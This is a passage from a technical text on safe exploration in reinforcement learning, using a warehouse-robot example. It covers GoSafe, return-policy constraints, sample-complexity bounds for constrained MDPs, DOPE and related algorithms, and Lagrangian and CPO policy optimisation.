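SafeOpt assumes that nobody can intervene once the agent has picked an option. On a real machine, a program can monitor what happens and take over. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to look for safe regions on the far side of a gap. It first runs SafeOpt from the machine's normal starting position. It then varies the starting position as well, to learn from which states a known safe controller can still rescue the machine. After that, it tries controllers from anywhere in the allowed range, including ones it has not certified, and switches to a safe controller as soon as the machine reaches the edge of the states from which rescue is known to be possible.

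The test of GoSafe used a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven rotating arm has to keep upright. GoSafe spent 20 tries on SafeOpt and 100 on learning where rescue was possible, then began a wider search in which it had to cut most tries short. It found a second safe region containing a slightly better controller, and the pole did not fall in any of several runs. A standard method that puts no penalty on failures found a similar controller after 28 tries with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tries with 7 failures in another. GoSafe needed around a hundred extra tries to avoid those failures, which is worthwhile for a fragile robot but probably not for a sturdy pendulum.

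GoSafe needs a safe controller to start with, smooth rewards and constraints, and measurements frequent enough for it to intervene in time. Even then, it is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller keeps the machine within the states from which GoSafe has learned to rescue it. GoSafe can cross a gap between two groups of controllers, but it can't take a machine through a dangerous place to reach a better place, because it would interrupt every attempt.

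### Keeping a way back

Some states trap the agent even though entering them violates no constraint. A rover that rolls gently into a crater breaks no limit on speed or impact, but if the walls are too steep to climb, it can never explore anywhere else.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the usual assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, known as ergodicity, with a constraint. If someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, it must be able to get home with high probability:

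$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the return policy leads from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability accounts for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent must also have one return policy that works across the plausible environments. Suppose it knows that a place has a way home, but the route is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and the agent can't tell which. Every plausible environment has a way back, but no single plan is reliable, so the agent shouldn't go there.

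Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states isn't enough. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards and how often.

Checking the constraint exactly is NP-hard, so in practice it takes far too long for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it by simulating a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it could measure the terrain ahead before entering it. They ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels (the required probability of getting home) and measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed.

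| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A safety constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, even at the strictest level in the table, but requiring certainty made exploration impossible. The rover also did badly when it planned with only its average estimate of the terrain, and at a required probability of 0.98 it performed as poorly as with no constraint. The Mars results come from one area, but in randomly generated grid worlds the constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent explored.

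*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with SafeOpt's. Its agent enters only states that it has certified as safe using smoothness and from which it can return. The method applies to environments with a finite number of states and deterministic outcomes for each action.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

The two-warehouse argument involves one untried action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove something similar about an agent's whole lifetime. They consider agents that are guaranteed to learn to act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

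$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward the agent can expect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most it could expect from that point on. This is a lenient standard because it ignores past mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it, since the best policy for an agent in the trap does equally badly.

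The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption, that the value in the true environment doesn't approach its maximum of 1, so the agent doesn't end up with nearly perfect rewards forever. Under these two conditions, for any event $E$, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause $E$ with at least some fixed probability. If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot that is unable to crash the plane, for example, presumably has little control over it.

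The proof first shows that the agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it tries one a thousand times and then gives up on it for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives perfect rewards forever after the 1,001st try. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent can't give up after a thousand tries, or after any other number. Now suppose one course of action destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time. The agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries, and because it must keep trying, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

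An agent that doesn't have to perform well in every environment can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives either 0 or 1 and might start giving 1 at some unknown time. At first, the agent believes there is a 1 in 4 chance that the second action already gives 1, and trying it once is worth more than never trying it (0.5875 against 0.5). After a failed try at step 100, the chance that it gives 1 at the next step is tiny, and the agent can expect to lose more reward than it gains by trying again. Stopping is reasonable given what the agent believes, although it might miss out on a better reward forever.

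Most reinforcement learning agents train in episodes, but Cohen and colleagues don't assume that the environment ever restarts. Their theorem still applies when it does, though the consequences may be less serious. A warehouse that resets every night is still a computable environment, so a strongly asymptotically optimal robot would still end up entering the pedestrian lane unless it lost the ability to. But a robot that only falls over is back at its starting position the next morning and continues learning. If a reset undoes all the damage, as in a simulator, the designer has little to worry about. The theorem still matters if the constraint must hold in every episode, because the reset comes after the violation. It also matters if the reset returns only the robot to its starting position and can't undo a pedestrian's injury.

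Another reason the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training is that most algorithms for episodic training assume the environment behaves the same way in every episode, so the thousandth try of an action has the same range of outcomes as the first. An agent that relies on this can abandon an action after a few bad results. The theorem also concerns an infinite lifetime and gives no estimate of how soon the event will happen.

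The second step of the proof still applies to agents that never stop choosing some actions at random. If entering the lane is one of four actions, an epsilon-greedy robot with e = 0.1 that passes the lane once per episode has a more than 99% chance of entering it at least once in 200 episodes.

### Questions to answer before training begins

1. **Which policy already meets the constraint, and how does the designer know?** If there isn't one, the agent has no safe first episode, and training has to begin in a simulator or with recorded data.
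2. **What can a reset repair?** The agent needs a way back from any state that a reset can't undo, and it needs to know that way before it enters.
3. **What connects the actions the agent has tried to those it hasn't?** The designer should write down the smoothness constant or the bound on the model's error, and where the number came from. The agent can't fully check it without taking the risks that it is supposed to rule out.
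4. **Do warnings leave enough time to act?** For a moving robot, this means comparing its stopping distance with how far it can see, including at corners.
5. **Can the agent reach the behaviour it needs from its safe starting point?** The designer can run the cautious algorithm in a simulator and compare its result with that of an unconstrained search. A large difference suggests an unsafe gap, and a different starting policy may be cheaper than crossing it.
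6. **Who can tell the agent about an action when nothing else can?** That person has to know the answer and be available when the agent needs it.

The warehouse robot can probably learn without breaking the gate rule if it has a reliable signal and enough room to stop. It doesn't have to discover by trial which entries break the rule, because those are known exactly in advance. Shelf collisions are harder to avoid, because nobody knows beforehand which speeds and turns will cause them on the real floor. But the owner has accepted 600 light collisions, so the robot can find out by trying.

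## Estimating how many more samples strict obedience costs

Even if an agent can learn without ever breaking its constraint, it may need far more time than an agent allowed to break it occasionally. Researchers can calculate how much more for small problems, where all S states and A actions can be listed and the agent can keep a separate record for every action in every state.

Suppose the designer divides the warehouse floor into 50 squares, gives the robot four moves, and ends each episode after H = 20 steps. The robot earns between 0 and 1 points per step, so at most 20 per episode. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot touches a shelf and 0 otherwise, and the limit d is an average of 5 touches per episode.

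### The price of an exact limit

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* calculates the number of episodes for two versions of this task. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy's reward may fall short of the best possible by ε, and its cost may exceed the limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may still fall short by ε, but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. The paper proves that its algorithm succeeds with high probability after about

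$$N_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The safety margin ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve.

If the designer accepts a loss of 2 points, the relaxed version takes about 400,000 episodes, and the final policy may touch shelves 7 times per episode instead of 5. The number of episodes the strict version takes depends on the margin ζ. The robot needs about 10 million episodes if the most careful policy touches shelves once per episode (ζ = 4), and about 160 million if that policy touches them four times (ζ = 1).

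When small violations are allowed, the number of samples needed matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint. By this measure, a constraint adds almost no samples unless the designer requires exact obedience.

### Where the factor of H²/ζ² comes from

After N episodes, the algorithm's estimates of reward and cost are off by roughly √(SAH³/N) on average. In the relaxed version, the algorithm uses a slightly higher limit, d + ε/2, and the error only has to shrink to about ε. Setting the error to ε gives the first formula directly.

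In the strict version, an estimation error could push the final policy over the limit. The algorithm therefore aims for a lower limit, d − Δ, so that the true cost stays below d even if the estimate is off by Δ. Shrinking the error to Δ takes SAH³/Δ² episodes. A larger Δ requires fewer episodes but also reduces the reward.

To see how much, imagine a robot that tosses a biased coin at the start of each episode. With probability Δ/ζ it follows the most careful policy, which costs d − ζ, and otherwise it follows the best policy that obeys the original limit, which costs at most d. Its expected cost is then at most

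$$\Bigl(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Bigr)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta.$$

The coin-tossing robot meets the lowered limit. It loses reward only in the careful episodes, and at most H points in each, so its average loss is at most ΔH/ζ. The best policy under the lowered limit earns at least as much reward on average.

To keep this loss within ε, the algorithm can lower the limit by at most Δ = εζ/H. (The paper uses half of this to leave room for other errors.) Substituting this Δ into SAH³/Δ² gives the strict formula. The algorithm has to estimate cost H/ζ times more precisely. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so it needs H²/ζ² times as many episodes.

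| Requirement | Safety margin ζ | Limit the algorithm aims for | Factor H²/ζ² | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Any | 6 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Strict | 4 | 4.6 | 25 | 10 million |
| Strict | 1 | 4.9 | 400 | 160 million |

In both strict rows, the coin flip results in the careful policy in 10% of episodes, with a loss of at most 2 points. When the margin is 4, each careful episode saves 4 touches, so using the careful policy in 10% of episodes lowers the average by 0.4 touches per episode. When the margin is 1, the same share lowers it by only 0.1, which leaves the algorithm a quarter as much room for error.

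Because costs can't be negative, ζ can't be larger than the limit. The formula therefore gives a large factor for a tight limit, even if some policy has zero cost. With a limit of 1 touch in 20 steps, the factor is at least 400. With a target rate of 1%, like the one Roy and colleagues set for lava, it is at least 10,000. At a limit of zero, the margin is zero and the formula gives no finite number, so it doesn't help with the gate rule.

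### A better algorithm would not remove the factor

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved that the extra cost is a property of the problem. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random outcome of any action in any state, as often as the learner asks. It doesn't have to drive the robot to a distant square before trying a move there. In their setting, tasks continue indefinitely and later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. For small ε and long horizons, any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

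$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples, apart from a factor that depends on how reliable the result must be. The relaxed version needs only about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), as in a problem without a constraint.

The proof uses a family of SA + 1 problems that differ only in how likely certain actions are to leave the agent where it is. One problem is the reference case, and each of the others changes this probability for a single action in a single state. The learner can't tell in advance which action differs, if any, so it has to test all of them precisely enough to detect a difference.

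The precision matters because a small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy look forbidden. Suppose the robot's best policy has a cost of exactly 5, but the robot estimates 5.4. Under relaxed feasibility, it can still use that policy. Under strict feasibility, with a margin of 1, the error of 0.4 would force it to use the careful policy in a large share of its episodes.

The same lower bound applies without a simulator, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* points out. A simulator can generate ordinary episodes, so an algorithm that needed fewer samples than the bound with ordinary episodes would also do so with a simulator, which is impossible. The paper's algorithm matches the bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, so being able to jump to any state reduces the number of samples needed by at most those factors.

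### What may happen before the final policy

Neither formula keeps the robot within its limit during training. The algorithm is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of moves the robot has rarely made. An unfamiliar aisle therefore looks safer than it would from the data alone, and the robot is more likely to try it. The lowered limit makes up for this only over the whole run.

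The size of this effect follows from the paper's bound on the signed sum of violations, which is roughly

$$\sqrt{SAH^3N}-N\Delta.$$

For the robot with a margin of 4, this expression rises to about 1 million excess touches after 2.5 million episodes and returns to zero only at 10 million. The real total could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a robot that exceeds its limit for millions of episodes and then stays below it for millions more. Because the sum is signed, episodes below the limit offset those above it, so the true excess could be even larger.

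The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies from training, and the robot picks one of them at random at the start of each episode. The mixture meets the limit on average, but some of its policies may exceed it even after deployment, which any limit on expected cost allows.

### Obeying in every episode

A stricter designer can require an expected cost of at most d in every training episode. The algorithm then needs prior knowledge, as the two identical-looking warehouses showed. Researchers usually give it a known safe policy with an expected cost $c_0$ below the limit. The difference $d-c_0$ is that policy's slack, which can't be larger than ζ.

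The robot can still learn something new because the limit applies to the expected number of shelf touches per episode. Suppose the known safe policy touches shelves once per episode, and the data so far suggest that a route through a narrow aisle leads to between 2 and 8 touches on average. If the robot always took the aisle, it might break the limit of 5. If it takes the aisle with probability 4/7 and follows the safe policy otherwise, the expected number of touches is at most 5 even in the worst case. The data it collects in the aisle then narrow the range. If the safe policy led to 4 touches instead of 1, the robot could take the aisle only a quarter of the time.

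Algorithms differ in how they treat the range from 2 to 8. OptCMDP, a planning algorithm by Efroni and colleagues (2020), uses the favourable end. In each episode it searches every environment that fits the data for the policy and environment that together give the highest reward, with the policy meeting the limit in that environment. It would plan for 2 touches in the aisle and send the robot through. If the true number is 8, the robot breaks the limit, but it learns that the aisle is bad and eventually stops using it. This is why the total violation grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

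Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, took the cautious end of the range for cost and the favourable end for reward. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

1. It estimates from past episodes where each move leads, what it earns and what it costs.
2. It adds a penalty to the cost of each move and a bonus to its reward. Both shrink as the robot makes the move more often.
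3. It runs the known safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including penalties, falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and d.
4. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest reward, including bonuses, among those whose cost with penalties is within the limit.

With high probability, no policy the algorithm runs exceeds the limit. The bonus has to be large, because otherwise the penalty would keep the robot away from everything unfamiliar.

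In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) argued that the reward bonus alone doesn't balance the penalty. When they implemented OptPess-LP, it kept choosing the known safe policy for long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), keeps the penalty on cost and the bonus on reward, and adds OptCMDP's optimism about where moves lead.

With that combination, a policy could obey the limit in the favourable environment but break it in the real one. DOPE prevents this by requiring the policy to meet the limit with the penalty added to its cost. In the favourable environment, the cost is therefore below the limit by at least the size of the penalty. Bura and colleagues prove that replacing the favourable environment with the real one can't raise the cost by more than that.

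DOPE+, from 2024, uses the same approach with tighter estimates. The table gives each algorithm's guarantee over N episodes, again for large N and without constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | Optimistic about | Pessimistic about | Regret | Total violation | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Where moves lead, and cost | Nothing | $H^2S\sqrt{AN}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AN}$ | None |
| OptPess-LP | Reward | Cost | $\dfrac{H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AN}}{d-c_0}$ | 0 | A safe policy and its cost |
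| DOPE | Reward, and where moves lead | Cost | $\dfrac{H^3S\sqrt{AN}}{d-c_0}$ | 0 | A safe policy and its cost |
| DOPE+ | As DOPE, with tighter estimates | As DOPE, with tighter estimates | $\dfrac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AN}}{d-c_0}$ | 0 | A safe policy and its cost |

The OptCMDP row uses the bound from Bura and colleagues. The bound from Liu and colleagues is larger by a factor of √S because they replace the number of possible transitions with its maximum value.

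The last three rows all divide by the safe policy's slack. Suppose the best policy really costs 5, but the penalties raise its estimated cost to 5.4. The robot can't run it in every episode, but it can alternate at random between it and the known safe policy. If the safe policy costs 1, the robot has to use it in about 9% of episodes, and if it costs 4, in about 29%. For small penalties, this share is roughly the penalty divided by the slack, and each safe episode can lose up to H points. This is the same trade as ΔH/ζ, except that it uses the slack of a policy the robot already has instead of the largest margin any policy could have. The penalties shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the total loss grows as √N.

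Regret also gives a number of episodes to compare with the earlier formulas. DOPE's average loss per episode falls to ε after about

$$\frac{S^2AH^6}{\varepsilon^2\,(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes. If the known safe policy is as careful as any policy can be, this is SH times the figure for a strict final policy. In the warehouse, it raises 10 million episodes to 10 billion. With DOPE+ the extra factor is only S, for a total of 500 million. All of these are upper bounds, so the true price of obeying throughout training may be lower. The improvement from DOPE to DOPE+ came from better estimates for the same task, which suggests that some of the earlier gap was due to the method.

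DOPE also has to wait before it can explore. At first the penalties are so large that even the known safe policy appears to break the limit. DOPE therefore runs only that policy for an initial phase of about

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-c_0)^2}$$

episodes. With a slack of 4, that is about 100 million episodes in the warehouse, or 1% of the 10 billion. During this phase the robot obeys its limit and its performance doesn't improve.

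### DOPE in simulation

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on small simulated problems. In one, the agent moves around a circle of three states. At each of 6 steps it can move on, which has no cost, or stay, which has a cost of 1 and pays the number of the state. The limit is 3 per episode. (The paper describes the payment as another cost to minimise, but then moving on would always be best, so it is presumably a reward.)

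Another problem models a device that plays media from a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each of 10 steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers one with probability 0.1. The agent should keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service on no more than 5 steps on average.

For each limit, the experimenters used the best policy whose expected cost was at most a fifth of that limit (0.6 and 1) as the known safe policy. They averaged the results over 20 runs and plotted them as curves.

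| Algorithm | Violations | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Many in both problems | Good in both problems, and quickest to level off in the media problem |
| AlwaysSafe (circle only) | None | Did not settle into √N growth in either of two variants |
| OptPess-LP | None | High in both problems, and still growing in a straight line in the media problem |
| DOPE | None | Grew in a straight line at first, then slowed to √N growth |

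AlwaysSafe, an earlier method, tightens the constraint by a rule of thumb. It works only when the designer can separate the features that matter for safety from the rest, so it could run only on the circle.

DOPE clearly beat OptPess-LP here, but the comparison doesn't show that the second kind of optimism was responsible, because the experimenters kept each algorithm's original penalty and the two differ greatly. OptPess-LP's penalty grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the main part of DOPE's grows at most with the square root of the number of states, because it takes into account how variable each move's outcome has been. On the circle, where each move always has the same outcome, that main part disappears.

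OptPess-LP's penalty is so large that it has to repeat the known safe policy for at least 230,000 episodes on the circle, a problem with three states and two actions, before it may try anything else. That figure comes from its own formula, for a safe policy with a cost of 0.6, a run of a million episodes and a 1% chance of failure. A version with DOPE's smaller penalties would have been a better test of the idea.

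Bura and colleagues also varied the known safe policy. Less cautious policies, which have less slack, led to lower regret, even though the regret bound rises as the slack shrinks. This is probably because a less cautious policy also earns more, so the agent loses less reward whenever it falls back on it. The difference was modest, and they concluded that the exact choice isn't crucial. Having the smallest bound is therefore not enough reason to pick the most cautious of several safe policies.

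### Starting without a known safe policy

Sometimes the designer has a policy that is safe but doesn't know its exact cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running the policy until its average cost is clearly below the limit. In the warehouse, with a slack of 4, a run of a billion episodes and a 1% chance of failure, the paper's bound on the length of this stage is about 5,300 episodes. The robot doesn't violate the constraint during this stage.

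If the designer knows only that some safe policy exists, the robot can't avoid all violations, but an algorithm can cap their total. Liu and colleagues gave such a cap for a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs to know the cost that some safe policy achieves but not the policy itself. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit that starts below d and gradually rises to it. The signed sum of violations stays below a constant however long training lasts. However, the constant grows as $H^5S^3A/(d-c_0)^2$, or about 100 billion touches in the warehouse with a slack of 4. At the worst possible rate of 15 excess touches per episode, the robot would need more than 6 billion episodes to reach it.

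Li and colleagues confine the violations to an estimation phase at the start. Their method also covers several rewards and several constraints at once, and it works like this:

1. The robot ignores reward and learns to reduce cost. If there are several constraints, a second learner keeps shifting weight towards those that the robot is doing worst on.
2. The phase ends when the robot's total cost so far is far enough below the limit that chance and learning errors can't explain the difference.
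3. The algorithm combines all the policies from this phase into one, which picks among them at random. With high probability, the combination is safe.
4. The rest of training uses this combination as its known safe policy.

With high probability, every policy after this phase obeys the constraint, and so does the final one. Each episode's cost is at most H, so the total violation, counting only the positive part of each episode's violation, is at most H times the number of episodes in the phase.

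The phase may still be long. Li and colleagues prove that, for one constraint, it ends within about $(S^2AH^4+H^2)/\zeta^2$ episodes. The main term is the same as in the formula for DOPE's initial phase, except that the safety margin replaces the known policy's slack. In the warehouse, it again comes to about 100 million episodes, but this time the robot may break the limit throughout. By these bounds, a known safe policy makes the initial phase safe but doesn't shorten it by much.

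The guarantee for later policies also depends on a random choice. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks either a new candidate policy or the safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit even if the candidate is as bad as the data allow. Suppose the designer did have a safe policy that costs 1. In the first episode, the robot would follow it with probability 15/19 and otherwise move completely at random, which could cost up to 20. The expected cost is at most 5, so this doesn't count as a violation, even though the robot has about a one in five chance of moving at random among the shelves.

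### From small problems to large ones

The formulas depend on the number of states, which stops being a useful measure of difficulty as problems grow. An arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, and a robot with a camera has far more than anyone could list. The algorithms also learn about each state separately, so they learn nothing about one aisle from a touch in another. A neural network can apply what it learned from similar states, which may make it much faster than the formulas suggest. But if it carries over a wrong conclusion, none of these safety guarantees apply. Bura and colleagues left the extension to such methods for future work, and algorithms for continuous problems rely on other assumptions.

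Even for small problems, the formulas can be far from any practical number. The estimate for a relaxed final policy in the warehouse was 400,000 episodes. By then, if the robot spread its moves evenly, it would have made each move from each square about 2,000 times at each step of the episode. With the constants that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* uses in its proof, and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm would still add a bonus of at least 28 points to a move that can earn at most 1 point. One part of that bonus alone would take about 13 million episodes to fall to 1 point. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with smaller constants.

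The lower bound is also limited because it comes from problems in which one action differs slightly from many identical ones. A real warehouse probably has features that make actions easier to tell apart, such as the width of an aisle. The bound proves that some problems are this hard, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

The designer can't use any version of these formulas to judge whether the 200 episodes the warehouse owner has planned on the real floor are enough, but the safety margin is still worth measuring. In a simulator, the designer can train one policy only to minimise touches and compare its count with the limit. If that policy still makes 4 touches against a limit of 5, the robot has little room for error, and the designer could move a few shelves further apart before training begins. In the small version of the problem, widening the margin from 1 touch to 2 would cut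 the 160 million episodes to 40 million. The saving on a real floor could be quite different, but the robot would have more room to explore without going over its limit.

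## Exploring when some violations during training are acceptable

For tasks with too many states to list, designers usually give the robot a neural network as its policy and train it in rounds. In each round, the robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm then estimates which actions turned out better than usual and changes the network to make them more likely.

Two quantities guide each change. The reward advantage, $A_r(s,a)$, is the extra reward the robot can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of what its current policy usually does there. The cost advantage, $A_c(s,a)$, is the extra cost it can expect from the same choice. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), two popular algorithms of this type, use only the reward advantage. Both keep the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates come from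 the old policy's episodes and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently.

Exploration in these algorithms is mostly undirected. The robot picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it keeps committing violations until training has made the actions that cause them unlikely. Most of the constrained versions reach that point sooner but don't prevent the early violations. They suit the warehouse's limit on shelf collisions, where the owner has agreed to allow 600, but not the gate rule.

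### A price that rises after the violation

PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. It replaces the reward advantage with

$$A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a),$$

and after each batch it adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr).$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the average cost per episode in the batch, and η sets how fast the multiplier moves. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-system tasks, uses this rule for its PPO-Lagrangian baseline. The method is popular partly because it requires little new code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the cost and the multiplier can oscillate, a serious problem that the method's simplicity hides.

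A few updates show why. Suppose the warehouse robot touches shelves 45 times per episode against a limit of 25, η is 0.025 and the multiplier λ starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each update changes the number of touches per episode by 20(1 − λ), and that this number can't fall below zero. The robot gains by touching more shelves to save time when λ is below 1, and by touching fewer when λ is above 1.

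| Update | Cost, standard rule | Multiplier | Cost, with a proportional term | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.50 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.25 | 45 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.88 | 35 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 2.06 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 1.72 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.09 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.47 | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 0.11 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 28.4 | 0.20 | 26.3 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 44.5 | 0.68 | 26.3 | 1.03 |

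Under the standard rule, the multiplier keeps rising until update 4, even though the number of shelf touches is already falling fast, because that number is still above the limit. By the time the multiplier comes down, the robot has stopped touching shelves altogether. The multiplier then drops so low that the number of touches climbs back over the limit. The average over the ten updates is about 28 touches, close to the limit, but the robot exceeds the limit in six of them.

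Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the standard rule as what control engineers call integral control, because the multiplier adds up past errors. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. The resulting method is called PID Lagrangian, after the initials of the three terms. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect of adding only a proportional term, equal to 0.025 times the current excess. The cost then drops below the limit once and settles near it. The robot still exceeds the limit in the first three updates, because no rule for setting the multiplier can undo a bad starting policy.

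A slower multiplier doesn't help in this example. With η at a tenth of its value, the cost rises to 115 before it starts to fall. A fast multiplier also causes trouble in real networks, because the multiplier scales the policy changes too. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trained simulated self-driving cars with two Lagrangian methods and found that the multiplier grew rapidly after violations and destabilised training. Raising PPO-Lagrangian's starting multiplier from 4 to 6 made the cars follow their routes less accurately without making them much safer. The experiment used a single random seed, so chance could explain part of the difference.

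The oscillation also appears in a broader comparison, OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which is part of the documentation for a constrained reinforcement learning software library. It covers runs of 10 million steps with five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian consistently optimized for high reward, but its cost swung widely, while the PID version had much smaller extremes. Sauté PPO, which adds the remaining cost budget to what the agent observes, also had smaller extremes. The plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may exclude some of the worst episodes.

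Researchers are still modifying the multiplier rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and reports less oscillation in simulation. Its rule includes the standard and PID rules as special cases. Other methods use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the constraint violation. *PPO-EAL* (2026) applied this method to a four-legged robot, but several runs exceeded the motor torque limit until another term damped the updates.

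*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a second network to set a separate multiplier for each state. It reports fewer violations during training than its baselines. The method builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, and that reuse may matter as much as the multiplier. Ray and colleagues point out that an algorithm without stored experience has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

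### Checking the predicted cost before each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the cost of a new policy before the robot runs it. At each update, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The states in these averages come from episodes of the current policy $\pi_k$, and the actions come from the candidate policy π. The last condition limits how much the action probabilities may change on average over those states. The trust region is the set of policies that meet this condition.

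Suppose the current policy has a cost of 20, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. CPO accepts a candidate whose actions have an estimated average cost advantage of 0.05, because the predicted cost is 20 + 100 × 0.05 = 25. If the true average is 0.08, the new policy has a cost of 28, because the factor of 100 turns an error of 0.03 in the estimate into an error of 3 in the predicted cost.

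The prediction also assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. If the new policy goes into a narrow aisle more often, the robot may touch more shelves than CPO predicted. The bound on the true cost allows for this:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This is the bound that allowed about 14 extra collisions per episode in the warehouse. It shrinks if the designer lowers δ, but then each update changes the policy less and the robot needs more batches. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the algorithm, first derived a stricter update with a guarantee that the constraint holds. It replaced that update because the steps would be too small in practice.

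The bound assumes that CPO solves its problem exactly, but CPO doesn't. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO approximates the reward and cost using samples from the current policy, and that these approximations are accurate only near that policy. CPO also treats the effect of each change to the network as linear, so it misses any upward curve in the cost. If the robot exceeds the limit and CPO predicts that no policy in the trust region will obey it, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most.

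CPO recalculates the weight on cost from scratch at every update, so it avoids the delayed swings of an accumulating multiplier. However, accumulation can correct a persistent error. If PPO-Lagrangian keeps underestimating the cost of its policy changes, the measured cost stays above the limit and the multiplier rises until the penalty is large enough. CPO carries nothing over from earlier violations to make this correction, so it may repeat the same error whenever it returns to the limit.

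### The Safety Gym comparison

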